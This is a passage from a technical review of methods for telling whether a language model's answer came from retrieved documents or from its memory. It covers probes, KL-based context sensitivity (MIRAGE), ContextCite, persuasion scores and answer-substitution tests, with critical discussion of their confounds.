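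A common substitute for testing whether the model used the documents is testing whether they support its answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a linear probe trained to detect answers that the retrieved text does not support. The probe reads the hidden states of a separate "observer" model, which is given the document, the question and the finished answer. One such probe was used for six different answering models. Because the observer did not write the answers, its hidden states can only reflect how the texts relate to each other. The answering model's hidden states presumably contain the same kind of information, so a probe on them could also score well without detecting whether the model used the documents.

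### Labels taken from conflicts

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, took their labels from the outcome of knowledge conflicts. They used ParaRel, a collection of simple facts, and four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters:

1. The model completes a sentence such as "OneDrive is owned by". Its answer counts as its memory, whether or not it is true.
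2. The experimenters pick three answers of the same type to which the model gives very low probabilities, such as Toyota.
3. The model reads "OneDrive is owned by Toyota. OneDrive is owned by" and completes the second sentence.
4. The experimenters label the case "context" if the model answers Toyota and "memory" if it repeats its earlier answer, Microsoft. They discard all other replies.
5. They train linear probes on the model's activity at the last token of the false answer, of the repeated subject and of the repeated relation ("is owned by").

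The experimenters tested each probe on a group of relations it had not seen in training, with equal numbers of both labels, so guessing would score 50%. The best accuracy was 87%, for Pythia 1.4B at the relation's last token in layer 15. Memory cases were rare, so balancing the data meant discarding most of the context cases. Accuracy varied depending on which context cases they kept, with a standard deviation of up to 11 percentage points.

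These probes predict the source from positions that come before the answer. They did better than chance even at the false answer in the first sentence, before the model had reached the sentence it had to complete. At that point a probe can only detect things that make one outcome more likely, such as how familiar the subject is. Tighidet and colleagues found that subjects in the memory cases appeared more often in a large collection of training text than subjects in the context cases.

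Control probes trained on the first token of the prompt scored about 50%, but this does not rule out familiarity. Many of the prompts begin with a word like "The", as in "The Kingdom of Hungary", and a transformer's hidden state at the first token contains no information about the words that follow. The last token of the subject's first mention would have been a better control, because by then the model has processed the whole name but not the false statement.

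Brink and colleagues object more generally that every example in this kind of training data contains a conflict, so the probe may learn how the model resolves conflicts instead of where its answers come from. Tighidet and colleagues list the reliance on conflicts as a limitation of their work, and say future work should cover cases where the two sources agree or are unrelated.

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) showed in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* that detecting a conflict is also different from predicting its outcome. They trained a probe for each task on Llama 3 8B. The first distinguished passages that contradicted the model's memory from passages that agreed with it, with about 90% accuracy, and worked best at layer 14. The second used only the contradicting passages to predict which answer the model would give, and worked best at layer 16.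 Zhao and colleagues infer that the model selects a source after detecting the conflict. The two-layer gap is weak evidence for that order, because a probe's best layer only shows where information is easiest to read. The first probe may also have worked without using information about the model's memory. The main test used Longpre and colleagues' edited passages, which may be unusual enough to detect even when the model hasn't memorized the original answer.

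### AttriWiki: one source at a time

To avoid conflicts altogether, Brink and colleagues built AttriWiki, a set of examples in which only one source should be able to supply the answer. They took passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o mini pick up to three names from each. For each name, they ran three closed-book tests on the model under study. These are the tests for King Henry III, who appears in a passage about the Battle of Evesham:

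- In a dialogue, Alice cannot remember who was king of England during the battle. Bob replies that he knows, and the model has to complete Bob's sentence.
- The model answers a plain question about who was king at the time.
- The model continues the passage itself, cut off just before the king's name first appears.

If the model produced the name in any of these tests, GPT-4o mini rewrote the passage without it, so that the model could supply it only from memory. If the model failed all three, GPT-4o mini kept the name and removed a different one, because otherwise a classifier could have identified the memory cases from traces of rewriting. It then added an unfinished sentence that the name would complete, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named". This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models.

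While the model completed the sentence, the researchers saved its hidden states at two positions. One was the first token of the answer, which exists even when the answer is wrong. The other was the last token of the name, by which point the model had written the whole name. A basic probe used only the final layer. A better one learned how to mix all the layers:

*h̄* = Σ*ₗ* α*ₗ* *hₗ*, and then *p* = σ(*w* · *h̄* + *b*),

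where the weights α*ₗ* sum to one and training sets them together with *w* and *b*. Nearly all the weight went to layers 10 to 24, with a peak at layer 16 for Llama, 19 for Mistral and 21 for Qwen when the probe read the first token. A third version replaced the linear formula with a small neural network.

The results are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores of the two classes. The F1 score for a class is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. For the "memory" class, precision is the share of the probe's "memory" labels that are right, and recall is the share of the memory cases that the probe finds.

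| Classifier | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, word counts | 0.652 | 0.660 | 0.675 |
| Text only, embeddings from another model | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.648 |
| Linear probe, final layer, first token | 0.841 | 0.844 | 0.835 |
| Linear probe, weighted layers, first token | 0.919 | 0.922 | 0.912 |
| Neural network, weighted layers, first token | 0.922 | 0.933 | 0.926 |
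| Linear probe, weighted layers, end of name | 0.948 | 0.958 | 0.935 |
| Neural network, weighted layers, end of name | 0.955 | 0.961 | 0.949 |

The text-only classifiers, which had no access to the model's hidden states, did better than guessing because the two classes differ slightly in wording. Words such as "countries" and "nationalities" were more common in the memory cases, while "towns" and "born in" were more common in the context cases. The probes scored much higher, so these differences can explain only part of their success.

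Brink and colleagues then tested the linear first-token probe on ParaRel conflicts, which were not in its training data. They compared it with Tighidet and colleagues' method, using that method's best layer for each model. The last two columns cover only facts about companies and products.

| Model | Earlier probe | AttriWiki probe | Earlier probe, companies | AttriWiki probe, companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
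| Mistral 7B | 0.745 | 0.806 | 0.333 | 0.369 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.640 | 0.771 | 0.411 | 0.541 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.757 | 0.793 | 0.762 | 0.633 |

The AttriWiki probe did better overall on all three models, but poorly on companies. When the classes are the same size, a classifier that always gives the same label scores 0.333, so on Mistral neither probe had learned much that applied to companies. Brink and colleagues attribute the AttriWiki probe's poor result on companies to its training data, which contains almost no facts about who owns which product.

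They conclude that training without conflicts is preferable, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because the new probe also read a later position and combined all the layers. A fair test would train the same probe, at the same position, once on data with conflicts and once on data without them.

The method requires little money or computing time. Adding Qwen to the study cost $2.33 in GPT-4o mini fees, and running each model took at most about 10 hours on one graphics processor. Once trained, the probe uses hidden states that the model computes anyway. But each model needs its own probe, and an update to the model may require new data and retraining.

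### Source or mere presence?

In AttriWiki, the answer is in the prompt in every context case and in no memory case. Searching the passage for the answer would therefore separate the two classes almost perfectly, as it would in Kahardipraja and colleagues' source test. The text-only classifiers don't test this rule, because their input doesn't identify which word is the answer. The probe may have learned a similar rule, since the hidden states include what the attention heads have copied from the passage. That would also explain why probes do better at the end of the name, where the complete name is available to match.

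*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) trains a probe on long repetitions to predict when a model is about to copy. It argues that the probe cannot be matching strings because it receives only one hidden state and never the text. This rules out a search by the probe itself, but the language model's attention heads may already have matched the strings and left the result in that hidden state.

Brink and colleagues also tested their probe on two outside datasets without retraining it. SQuAD questions come with a passage that contains the answer, and the researchers removed questions the model could answer without the passage. WebQuestions has no passages, so the answers must come from memory. The linear probe labelled 92–99.6% of SQuAD cases as context and 95.5–99.6% of WebQuestions cases as memory. However, each dataset contains only one class, and a simple rule that chooses "context" when there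 is a passage and "memory" when there isn't would score 100% on both.

Brink and colleagues anticipated this objection and added randomly chosen passages to questions that the model could answer from memory. The probe still labelled 92% of the answers as memory, so it doesn't just detect that a passage is there. In a harder test on Llama, the unrelated passage happened to contain the words of the correct answer. The linear probe's accuracy was 0.724 and the neural-network probe's was 0.541. The researchers reasonably conclude that the neural-network probe relied more on repeated words.

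They describe 0.724 as well above chance. But if the passages are unrelated, which they did not check, every answer in this test should count as memory. A probe that always answered "memory" would then score 1.0, while the linear probe would be wrong in 28% of cases, compared with 8% when the passages were random. The presence of the words alone apparently changed a substantial share of the probe's labels. Some of the changed labels may have been right, because a word's presence in the prompt can make a model more likely to produce it.

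The last of these tests used questions that the model could answer either from memory or from the passage, and the probe labelled 87.1% of the answers as context. Brink and colleagues use this result to answer another objection, that the probe might only detect whether the model knows the fact. In training, the model knew the fact in every memory case and in none of the context cases. If the probe detected only that, it should have labelled these answers as memory.

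This is a good reply to that objection, but they go further and say that models "overwhelmingly default to the contextual channel". These cases are overdetermined, meaning that either the context or the model's memory could have supplied the answer, so nobody knows which one did. A probe that detected only the presence of the answer would also label most of these cases as context.

Putting all the tests side by side shows what they can and cannot separate:

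| Test | Answer's words in the prompt | Prompt supports the answer | Correct label | Result for the linear first-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriWiki, name removed | No | No | Memory | Macro-F1 of 0.91–0.92 for both AttriWiki classes |
| AttriWiki, name kept | Yes | Yes | Context | Same test |
| WebQuestions | No | No | Memory | 95.5–99.6% correct |
| SQuAD | Yes | Yes | Context | 92–99.6% correct |
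| Conflict, model gives the remembered answer | No | No | Memory | Macro-F1 of 0.77–0.81 for both kinds of conflict case |
| Conflict, model gives the planted answer | Yes | Yes | Context | Same test |
| Random passage | No | No | Memory | 92% correct |
| Unrelated passage containing the answer | Yes | No | Memory | 72.4% correct |
| Both sources sufficient | Yes | Yes | Unknown | 87.1% labelled context |

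The unrelated passages that contain the answer provide the only evidence that the probe does more than detect the answer's words. None of these tests can distinguish a probe that detects where the answer came from from one that detects whether the prompt supports it, because in every example that has a correct label, that label is "context" exactly when the prompt supports the answer. The tests also contain no known example of the hard case, in which the model answers from memory and the document also supports the answer.

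As a control, researchers could run an observer model, such as Mistral, on the passages and answers produced with Llama, and train a probe on Mistral's hidden states to predict Llama's labels. If this probe did as well as the original one, the original would probably be detecting a relation between the texts. If it did clearly worse, especially on facts stored in only one of the two models, that would be evidence that the original probe detects something specific to how Llama produced the answer.

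### Do answers from the wrong source contain more errors?

Brink and colleagues also used SQuAD questions to test whether the probe's labels help predict errors. When the model knew the answer, they gave it a random passage, so it should have used memory. When it didn't, they gave it the right passage, so it should have used the context. A mismatch means the probe's label differs from the source the model should have used.

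Answers from the wrong source were incorrect more often, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Using the wrong source raised the error rate by up to about 70% when the model should have used memory, and by about 30% when it should have used the passage. These appear to be relative increases, so a 70% rise would take an error rate of 20% to 34%. Many answers from the right source were also incorrect, so the label can't replace checking the answer.

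The two analyses count the same event differently, which weakens the interpretation. Suppose the model can't answer a question from memory, receives the right passage, and the probe labels its reply as memory. The SQuAD accuracy test counts this as an error by the probe, while the error analysis counts it as the model using the wrong source. The link with wrong answers suggests that these disagreements are not just random noise in the probe. But a probe that only detects whether the answer appears in the prompt would produce the same link, because a wrong answer taken from a random passage is in the prompt, while one the model makes up instead of using the right passage usually isn't.

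### Probes for generated code

Nearly all this work concerns short factual answers, but *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) studies Python programming. Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters first solved a programming problem. The researchers then told each model that a function in its solution had been deprecated and removed from the language, and asked for a new solution. If the model still used the function, they counted the new solution as coming from memory.

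The models mostly kept using the removed function despite the notice, and even the largest one did so in about 83% of its solutions. Models followed the context much more often in most of the question-answering experiments. This task is different, though, because the model has to find another way to write the program instead of just copying a name.

Bae and colleagues trained linear probes on code that reached almost 100% accuracy when tested on code. When they instead trained the probes on questions about capitals and Olympic winners, accuracy on code was close to 50% at most layers. The 80.65% in the paper's abstract is the best result from 76 layers across the three models, and came from layer 20 of the 8-billion-parameter model. At one layer of the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell to 28%, because the probe had found a real difference between the two classes but mostly labelled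 them the wrong way round. A user who had to pick a layer in advance could not have relied on such a probe.

It is also doubtful that these probes detect the source. The paper describes the labels as parametric or conflicting knowledge, but lists the code data as 234 "conflict" and 234 "true" statements, which suggests that the label records whether the prompt contained a false statement. The results on questions also support this reading. When the prompt gave a false capital, the 8-billion-parameter model repeated it in only about 4 of 870 cases, far too few to train a probe on answers taken from the context. About 67% of the statements in the two question datasets are conflicts, and probes on the first layer scored 66–67%, as they would by always choosing "conflict". If this reading is right, the near-perfect accuracy on code shows that the models' hidden states reflect a notice about a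 removed function, even though their answers mostly don't follow it.

### Reading a signal and relying on it

A probe can also find information that has little effect on the model's choice. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave models false claims that sounded either authoritative ("The grass is definitely purple") or doubtful ("There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple"). Models followed the authoritative version much more often. For each layer, the researchers then calculated a direction as the average difference between the hidden states for authoritative and doubtful versions of true claims. They used true claims so that the direction would not simply encode a conflict between the prompt and the model's memory.

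In one experiment, such directions were taken from questions about states and tested on questions about countries, and vice versa. They separated authoritative from doubtful claims almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.995 at every layer. Yet altering the hidden state along the direction at any single layer had an effect of at most 0.038, while the wording itself changed the models' behaviour by 0.45 to 0.49. A probe built on this direction would score very well, even though the direction by itself hardly affected which source the model followed.

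The model may still use the information. When Shih and colleagues swapped it between authoritative and doubtful prompts at eight layers, using questions about colours and directions from the same task, this reproduced 30–68% of the wording's effect, depending on the model. So the model may use a signal spread over many layers, but a high probe score alone cannot show this. A similar test for AttriWiki would be to change the hidden states along the probe's direction and see whether the model's answers switch source.

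Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) made this kind of change in *Context or Knowledge*, although they mainly studied what a model reports about its source. A model answers "Paris" after reading either "The capital of France is Paris" or "Snow melted slowly on the hills". When asked where the answer came from, it reports the document in the first case and its own knowledge in the second. A transformer stores vectors for every token it has processed, and its attention heads read them when it processes later tokens. The researchers copied the stored vectors for the question and answer from one run into the other, leaving the document unchanged. The report then switched in every case they tested, on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Removing or replacing the document after the model had answered never changed the report.

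The source report therefore depends on a trace that the model leaves while answering. In the two smaller models, Afendulev and colleagues also reversed 98.9–100% of the reports by shifting the stored vectors along one direction per layer, while shifts along random directions reversed at most 1.1%. Applying the same shift while the model was still answering sometimes changed which source supplied the answer. This effect was weaker and depended on the prompt, but it is better evidence than a probe score that the trace is connected to the source the model uses.

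Even so, the trace has the same ambiguity as AttriWiki's labels. The document contains the answer in the "Paris" runs but not in the runs about snow, so Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether the trace records that evidence was available, that the model used it, or both. They also kept only the runs in which the model's original report was the expected one, so the experiment doesn't measure how accurate these reports are.

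Better labels could resolve this ambiguity. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) start from answers containing a number, usually a date, that also appears in the retrieved passages. They run a substitution test on that number and label the answer as context if the model switches to the new number, or as memory if it repeats the old one. Researchers could attach these labels to the hidden states from the first run, when the original number was always in the passages, so a probe that detected only its presence would do no better than guessing. The labels would still be imperfect, because a model that switches to the new number might have given the old one from memory anyway. Abbas and colleagues tested only signals from the model's output probabilities, and those measured with the passages in the prompt were indistinguishable from chance on five of six models. Hidden states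 hold more information than output probabilities, and the researchers note that methods based on hidden states might do better.

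## Can the source be found by removing the document?

Removing the document and measuring how much the answer's probability changes is simpler than training a probe. It needs only the model's output probabilities, while training a probe takes thousands of labelled examples and access to the model's hidden states. If an answer was almost certain with the document and very unlikely without it, the document made a difference. The result is harder to interpret when the answer was likely either way.

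### Comparing the same answer with and without the document

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use this comparison as the first step of MIRAGE, their method for matching parts of an answer to retrieved documents. They adapted it from machine translation, where it picks out the words of a translation that depend on the surrounding text. It works as follows:

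1. The model answers the question with the documents in its prompt.
2. The software feeds the finished answer back to the model twice, once with the documents and once without. At every position, it records the probabilities of all possible next tokens.
3. For each token of the answer, it measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.

The model doesn't write a new answer in step 2. Both runs contain the same question and the same earlier tokens of the answer, so only the documents differ. The context sensitivity of the token at position *i* is

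m*ᵢ* = KL(P_ctx ‖ P_no-ctx) = Σ*ₜ* P_ctx(*t*) × ln[P_ctx(*t*) / P_no-ctx(*t*)],

where P_ctx and P_no-ctx are the model's probabilities at that position with and without the documents, and the sum covers every token *t* in the vocabulary. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the documents change nothing, and it has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

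To see how it behaves, treat the answer token and "anything else" as the only two outcomes. Suppose the model already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and a document that agrees raises the probability of "Berlin" from 0.95 to 0.98. Then

0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.95) + 0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.05) ≈ 0.012 nats.

Now suppose a document contains a substituted answer, such as "Taiwan" in the passage about the First World War, and raises its probability from 0.001 to 0.90. Then

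0.90 × ln(0.90 / 0.001) + 0.10 × ln(0.10 / 0.999) ≈ 5.9 nats.

The score for "Taiwan" is almost 500 times the score for "Berlin", and nobody would doubt that "Taiwan" came from the document.

But a high score doesn't always mean the document supplied the token. Suppose a document wrongly says that London is the capital of Poland, and the model still answers "Warsaw", with a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.90. The KL divergence is about 0.31 nats, or 25 times the score for "Berlin", even though the model's answer contradicts the document. KL measures how far the document moved the prediction, but not in which direction. The change in the answer's own log-probability would at least be negative for "Warsaw", which correctly shows that the document made that answer less likely.

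Removing the document can also change the probabilities for reasons unrelated to the fact in question. Models often begin an answer with a phrase like "According to the text", which is less likely when there is no text. A score averaged over a whole sentence would include this effect.

### When either source would have been enough

The "Berlin" answer is overdetermined, meaning that the document or the model's memory alone would have been enough to produce it. With the document in the prompt, the attention heads may copy "Berlin" from the passage, the model may recall it, or both may contribute. Without the document, memory still supplies the answer, so the probability of "Berlin" hardly changes, even if the model copied it from the document the first time. Low context sensitivity shows that the model didn't need the document, but the model may still have used it.

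Sometimes it is enough to know that the model didn't need the document. In the earlier example of a shop's 30-day refund policy, a low score would mean that the model gives the same answer without reading the policy. But the shop also needs to know whether the answer will change when the policy does, and it can't learn that from the score, because a model that would have guessed 30 days may still follow a policy that states 14.

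The same difficulty arises between two documents, where it has a mathematical form. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, score each passage C*ᵢ* by the conditional mutual information

I(C*ᵢ*; T | all other passages),

where T is the model's prediction. This is the information that the passage provides about the prediction beyond what the other passages already provide. They show that if two passages are exact duplicates, both score zero. For attribution, a well-remembered fact acts like a duplicate of the document that nobody can take out of the prompt.

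Sengupta and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because repeating a claim shouldn't make it look more important. They say that if two people tell a traveller to turn left, an explanation should credit the first and give the second almost no credit. But for exact duplicates, their score gives neither person any credit, even though the traveller turned left because of the advice. They also say that adding a redundant passage leaves the other passages' scores unchanged, which can't be right if the new passage duplicates one that had a positive score.

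By contrast, the probe of Brink and colleagues attributes 87.1% of answers to the context when either source would suffice. Behaviour alone can't show whether the probe or the removal test is right, because a model that copied "Berlin" from the document and one that recalled it both answer "Berlin" with or without the document. Any change to the prompt may also change how the model draws on its sources. Researchers could instead leave the prompt alone and block the model's attention to "Berlin" in the passage, but the model might then recall the answer, which would hide the fact that it had been copying.

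### How much change is enough?

To turn its scores into decisions, MIRAGE needs a cut-off, and Qi and colleagues tried two kinds. The simpler one needs no training data. It flags a token as context-sensitive if

m*ᵢ* ≥ m̄ + σ,

where m̄ is the mean of the answer's own scores and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose an answer has five tokens with scores of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.06. The mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is also 0.02, so the cut-off is 0.04 and the rule flags the last token. Now multiply every score by 100. The cut-off rises to 4 and the rule flags the same token, now with a score of 6.

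The documents barely affected any token in the first answer but completely changed at least one prediction in the second. The rule treats the two answers alike because it only picks out the tokens that were most sensitive compared with the rest. It therefore can't establish that the context had no effect on a whole answer, which is what someone checking a retrieval system would want to know.

A fixed threshold can separate the two answers. At 2 nats, for example, it would flag no tokens in the first and one in the second. Qi and colleagues chose the threshold that agreed best with human annotators on 142 examples from XOR-AttriQA, a question-answering dataset in five languages. But the annotators had judged whether each document supported the answer, not whether the model had used it. In the "Berlin" case, the document fully supports the answer and the sensitivity is close to zero, so tuning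 on such cases would lower the threshold. A threshold chosen this way may therefore be poor at detecting whether the model used the document.

MIRAGE's test results also measure agreement with annotators about whether a document supports an answer, not whether the answer came from it. With the calibrated threshold, MIRAGE agreed with the annotators in up to 86.7% of cases on average, compared with 83.4% for the uncalibrated rule. An entailment model (a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another) reached 84.2% with the help of machine translation. MIRAGE's results are good for a method that uses only the answering model's own computations.

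After flagging a token, MIRAGE looks for the documents that influenced it. It finds the token that the model would have preferred without the documents, then computes how strongly each document token affects the gap between the two tokens' probabilities. It keeps the three highest-scoring document tokens, or the top 5%, and lists the documents that contain them. This step always produces at least one document, so MIRAGE can link a token to no document only if the cut-off in the first step leaves that token unflagged.

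One such verdict concerned an answer to a question about how a library's bar codes set off its security alarm. The model, Zephyr 7B, wrote that entering the code on the keypad can prevent false alarms, and cited Document 3, which explains how to silence a home security system after setting it off by accident. An entailment model also attributed the sentence to Document 3, but MIRAGE, using the uncalibrated rule, attributed it to no document.

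Qi and colleagues agree with MIRAGE's result because the document describes stopping an alarm, not preventing one. The document indeed doesn't support the sentence, but a keypad is an odd thing to mention in an answer about library books. The most natural explanation is that the model took it from Document 3 and misread the passage. If so, MIRAGE missed a document that the model used. Under the uncalibrated rule, "no document" means only that no token in the sentence scored far enough above the average.

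### Removing sentences at random

MIRAGE's first step removes all the documents together. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, instead remove random selections of sentences, which lets them estimate the effect of each one:

1. Software splits the context into *d* sentences and draws a random list *v* of ones and zeros, one for each sentence. It keeps the sentences marked 1 and deletes the others, so each has an even chance of staying.
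2. The model computes the probability *f*(*v*) of the original response with only those sentences in the prompt.
3. The software converts this probability to log-odds, *g*(*v*) = ln[*f*(*v*) / (1 − *f*(*v*))], which can take any value from minus to plus infinity.
4. After repeating this for *n* random lists, it fits a linear model, *g*(*v*) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w_d v_d*.

The weight *w_j* is the attribution score of sentence *j*, and estimates how much keeping that sentence raises the log-odds of the response. To choose the weights, ContextCite uses a method called LASSO, which minimises

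Σ*ᵢ* [*g*(*vᵢ*) − *b* − Σ*ⱼ* *wⱼvᵢⱼ*]² + λ Σ*ⱼ* |*wⱼ*|.

The last term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. This makes sense because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it reduces the number of runs the method needs. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough to find the two important sentences among 98.

Raising an answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.98 adds 0.95 to its log-odds, and raising it from 0.001 to 0.90 adds 9.1. The second change is less than ten times the first in log-odds, but almost 500 times the first in KL. Whether the document's effect on "Berlin" looks negligible therefore depends partly on the scale.

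Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite mainly on Llama 3 8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini. It generally predicted the effect of deleting text better than attention weights, gradients or text similarity. It also ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential sentence in over 95% of attacks. This is an easy case for a removal test, because the model is very unlikely to have produced the attacker's text from memory.

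They estimate that the runs take 32 times as much computation as generating the response. The runs can be done in parallel, and one set is enough to attribute every statement in a response. MIRAGE needs two ordinary passes through the model, plus a more computationally demanding backward pass for each flagged token. Later work has tried to reduce the computation needed for sentence-level scores. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of deleting each sentence separately, for example by using a smaller model as a stand-in, although smaller models give less faithful scores. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns to predict the effects of deletions from the attention of individual heads. Both methods approximate the effects of removal, so they can't be expected to solve overdetermination.

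Deleting random sets of sentences helps when the documents state the answer more than once. Suppose two sentences both state an answer that the model doesn't know. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, so a test that removes one sentence at a time would give both a score of zero. ContextCite sometimes deletes both, so an ordinary linear fit would give each about half the weight it would get if it were the only one. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured a loss of this kind on long documents. When a copy of the relevant text was present, the original received about a third of the score it had in control cases, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0.

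But deleting random sentences from the document doesn't remove what the model has memorised. If memory alone makes the answer almost certain, the answer stays likely whatever the software deletes, and every sentence scores close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say it may be unintuitive for users, because a sentence that plainly supports the answer can get a low score.

They also describe a problem with keeping the earlier part of the answer fixed. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", the age follows from the birth year, so deleting the birth date from the document may hardly affect the second sentence. MIRAGE has the same problem, sometimes within a single name. Once the model has the first token of an unusual name, it can often complete the rest without the document.

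### Scores before and after the model learns the facts

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested whether a document's attribution score falls once the model has learned the fact it states. They fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity texts and compared the scores before and after. The training worked, as Llama 3 8B's closed-book accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3 8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%.

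Three of the four methods tested, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, calculate their scores from the probability of the response, and these scores fell after fine-tuning. The fourth, TokenShapley, compares hidden states instead, and its scores changed only slightly. A low score from ContextCite can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already learned its contents in training.

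Trinh and colleagues also tried to recover the source from the scores. Each of 1,987 questions came with three segments from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts the model had not been trained on. The researchers used simple rules to turn the scores into labels, such as assuming that a segment with a below-average score was already in the model's weights. All the methods were close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the best reached 52%.

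This result is hard to interpret because each segment's label recorded whether it came from the training texts, not whether the model relied on memory when it answered. A model can copy from a familiar segment in the prompt, and it can ignore an unfamiliar one that doesn't help. Even a perfect measure of whether the model used a segment would therefore disagree with many of these labels. The fall in scores after training is better evidence, because in that comparison the researchers changed only what the model knew.

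### Persuasion and susceptibility

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, use a similar formula to ask how easily a document can change an answer. The persuasion score of a context *c* for a question *q* is

ψ(*c*, *q*) = KL(p(A | *c*, *q*) ‖ p(A | *q*)),

where A stands for the answer. The susceptibility score of the question is the average over possible contexts:

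χ(*q*) = Σ*_c* p(*c*) ψ(*c*, *q*).

The persuasion score looks like MIRAGE's formula but has a different baseline. MIRAGE uses a prompt without any context, whereas the persuasion score uses p(A | *q*), the average of the model's answer probabilities over all the contexts. This average makes susceptibility equal to the mutual information between context and answer.

Suppose two contexts are equally likely, and one makes the model certain of "London" while the other makes it certain of "Paris". The baseline gives each city a probability of 0.5, so each context has a persuasion score of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the question's susceptibility is the same. If the model answers "Warsaw" with the same confidence whichever context it gets, all the scores are zero.

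Du and colleagues calculated these scores for 122 kinds of facts on Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They used 600 short contexts for each kind, so a single susceptibility score takes hundreds of runs, even though they looked only at the first token of the answer. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real people and places were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 open questions. Susceptibility also fell as an entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

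The scores are only loosely related to the model's final answer. Contexts whose answer the 6.9-billion-parameter model gave had significantly higher persuasion scores than other contexts for 59% of the open questions, but only 34% of the yes-or-no questions. Like context sensitivity, the persuasion score has no direction, so a context can score highly by shifting the model towards an answer that is neither the context's nor the model's original one.

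Susceptibility is also an average, so it could indicate that the model is likely to rely on its memory for a certain question, but not whether it did so after reading a given document. Du later worked with Minder and others on the direction in the hidden states that steers models towards either the document or their memory.

### Replacing the answer instead of removing the document

Abbas and colleagues argue that removing a document is a weak test of an answer's source because it takes away the text's support for every possible answer at once, leaving the model with only its memory. If the answer in the document is instead replaced with a different one, the model has to choose between the document's answer and the one it remembers.

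The two tests give different results for a model that knows the answer but reads the document anyway:

| How the model behaves | Document removed | Answer in the document replaced |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't know the answer and needs the document | The answer changes | It gives the new answer |
| It knows the answer but copies the document | The answer stays | It gives the new answer |
| It knows the answer and ignores the document | The answer stays | It keeps the old answer |
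| It knows the answer and copies the document unless the two conflict | The answer stays | It keeps the old answer |

Replacing the document separates the second row from the third, which removing it can't do. But the third and fourth rows look the same in both tests, even though the model copied the original document in the fourth. Replacement shows which source the model follows when the two conflict. They didn't conflict in the original run, so the original answer may have come from the other source.

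Abbas and colleagues ran a substitution test on numbers, mostly dates. In 220 cases, Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original number without any passages, so a removal test would suggest that the passages weren't needed. Yet when the researchers changed the number in the passages, the model gave the new one in 191 of these cases, or 87%. That is very close to the share that Brink and colleagues' probe labelled as context when both sources sufficed. The two studies used different questions, so the similarity could be a coincidence, and nobody has checked whether the two methods agree about individual answers.

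The result also depends on the replacement. The table shows how often the model kept the original number when the researchers moved the date by different amounts.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

In one case, edited passages gave 1866 as a date for the Seljuk Empire, a medieval state, and the model answered that the empire began in 1037. The test counts this as an answer from memory, but the model may have read the date and rejected it as absurd. Passages with the smallest changes are closest to ordinary documents because they give the model the least reason to reject them.

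A substitution experiment will also overstate the role of memory if it leaves the old answer visible somewhere. At first, Abbas and colleagues replaced the number in the text of each passage but not in its title. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could describe events in 2029, and a model that answered "2016" may have read it in the title. After they corrected this and excluded questions that contained the number, the share of answers that Qwen2.5 7B apparently gave from memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

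Sometimes the model openly draws on both sources. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5 14B gave the date from the passages, then added the date it remembered and said the source seemed wrong. The researchers count these answers as coming from context, because the model did assert the new date. Leaving them out would have raised the share of answers from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%. A single label for the whole answer doesn't show that the main claim came from the passages and the objection from memory.

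Replacement requires generating a new answer for each claim and knowing which words to replace. Abbas and colleagues therefore checked whether less demanding removal tests could predict its result. Averaging over six models, they measured how well the tests did by the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5.

| What the method compares | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| Probabilities at the disputed number, with and without all passages | 0.79 |
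| Probabilities of the whole sentence, with and without all passages | 0.67–0.70 |
| Effect of removing or keeping single passages | 0.59–0.67 |

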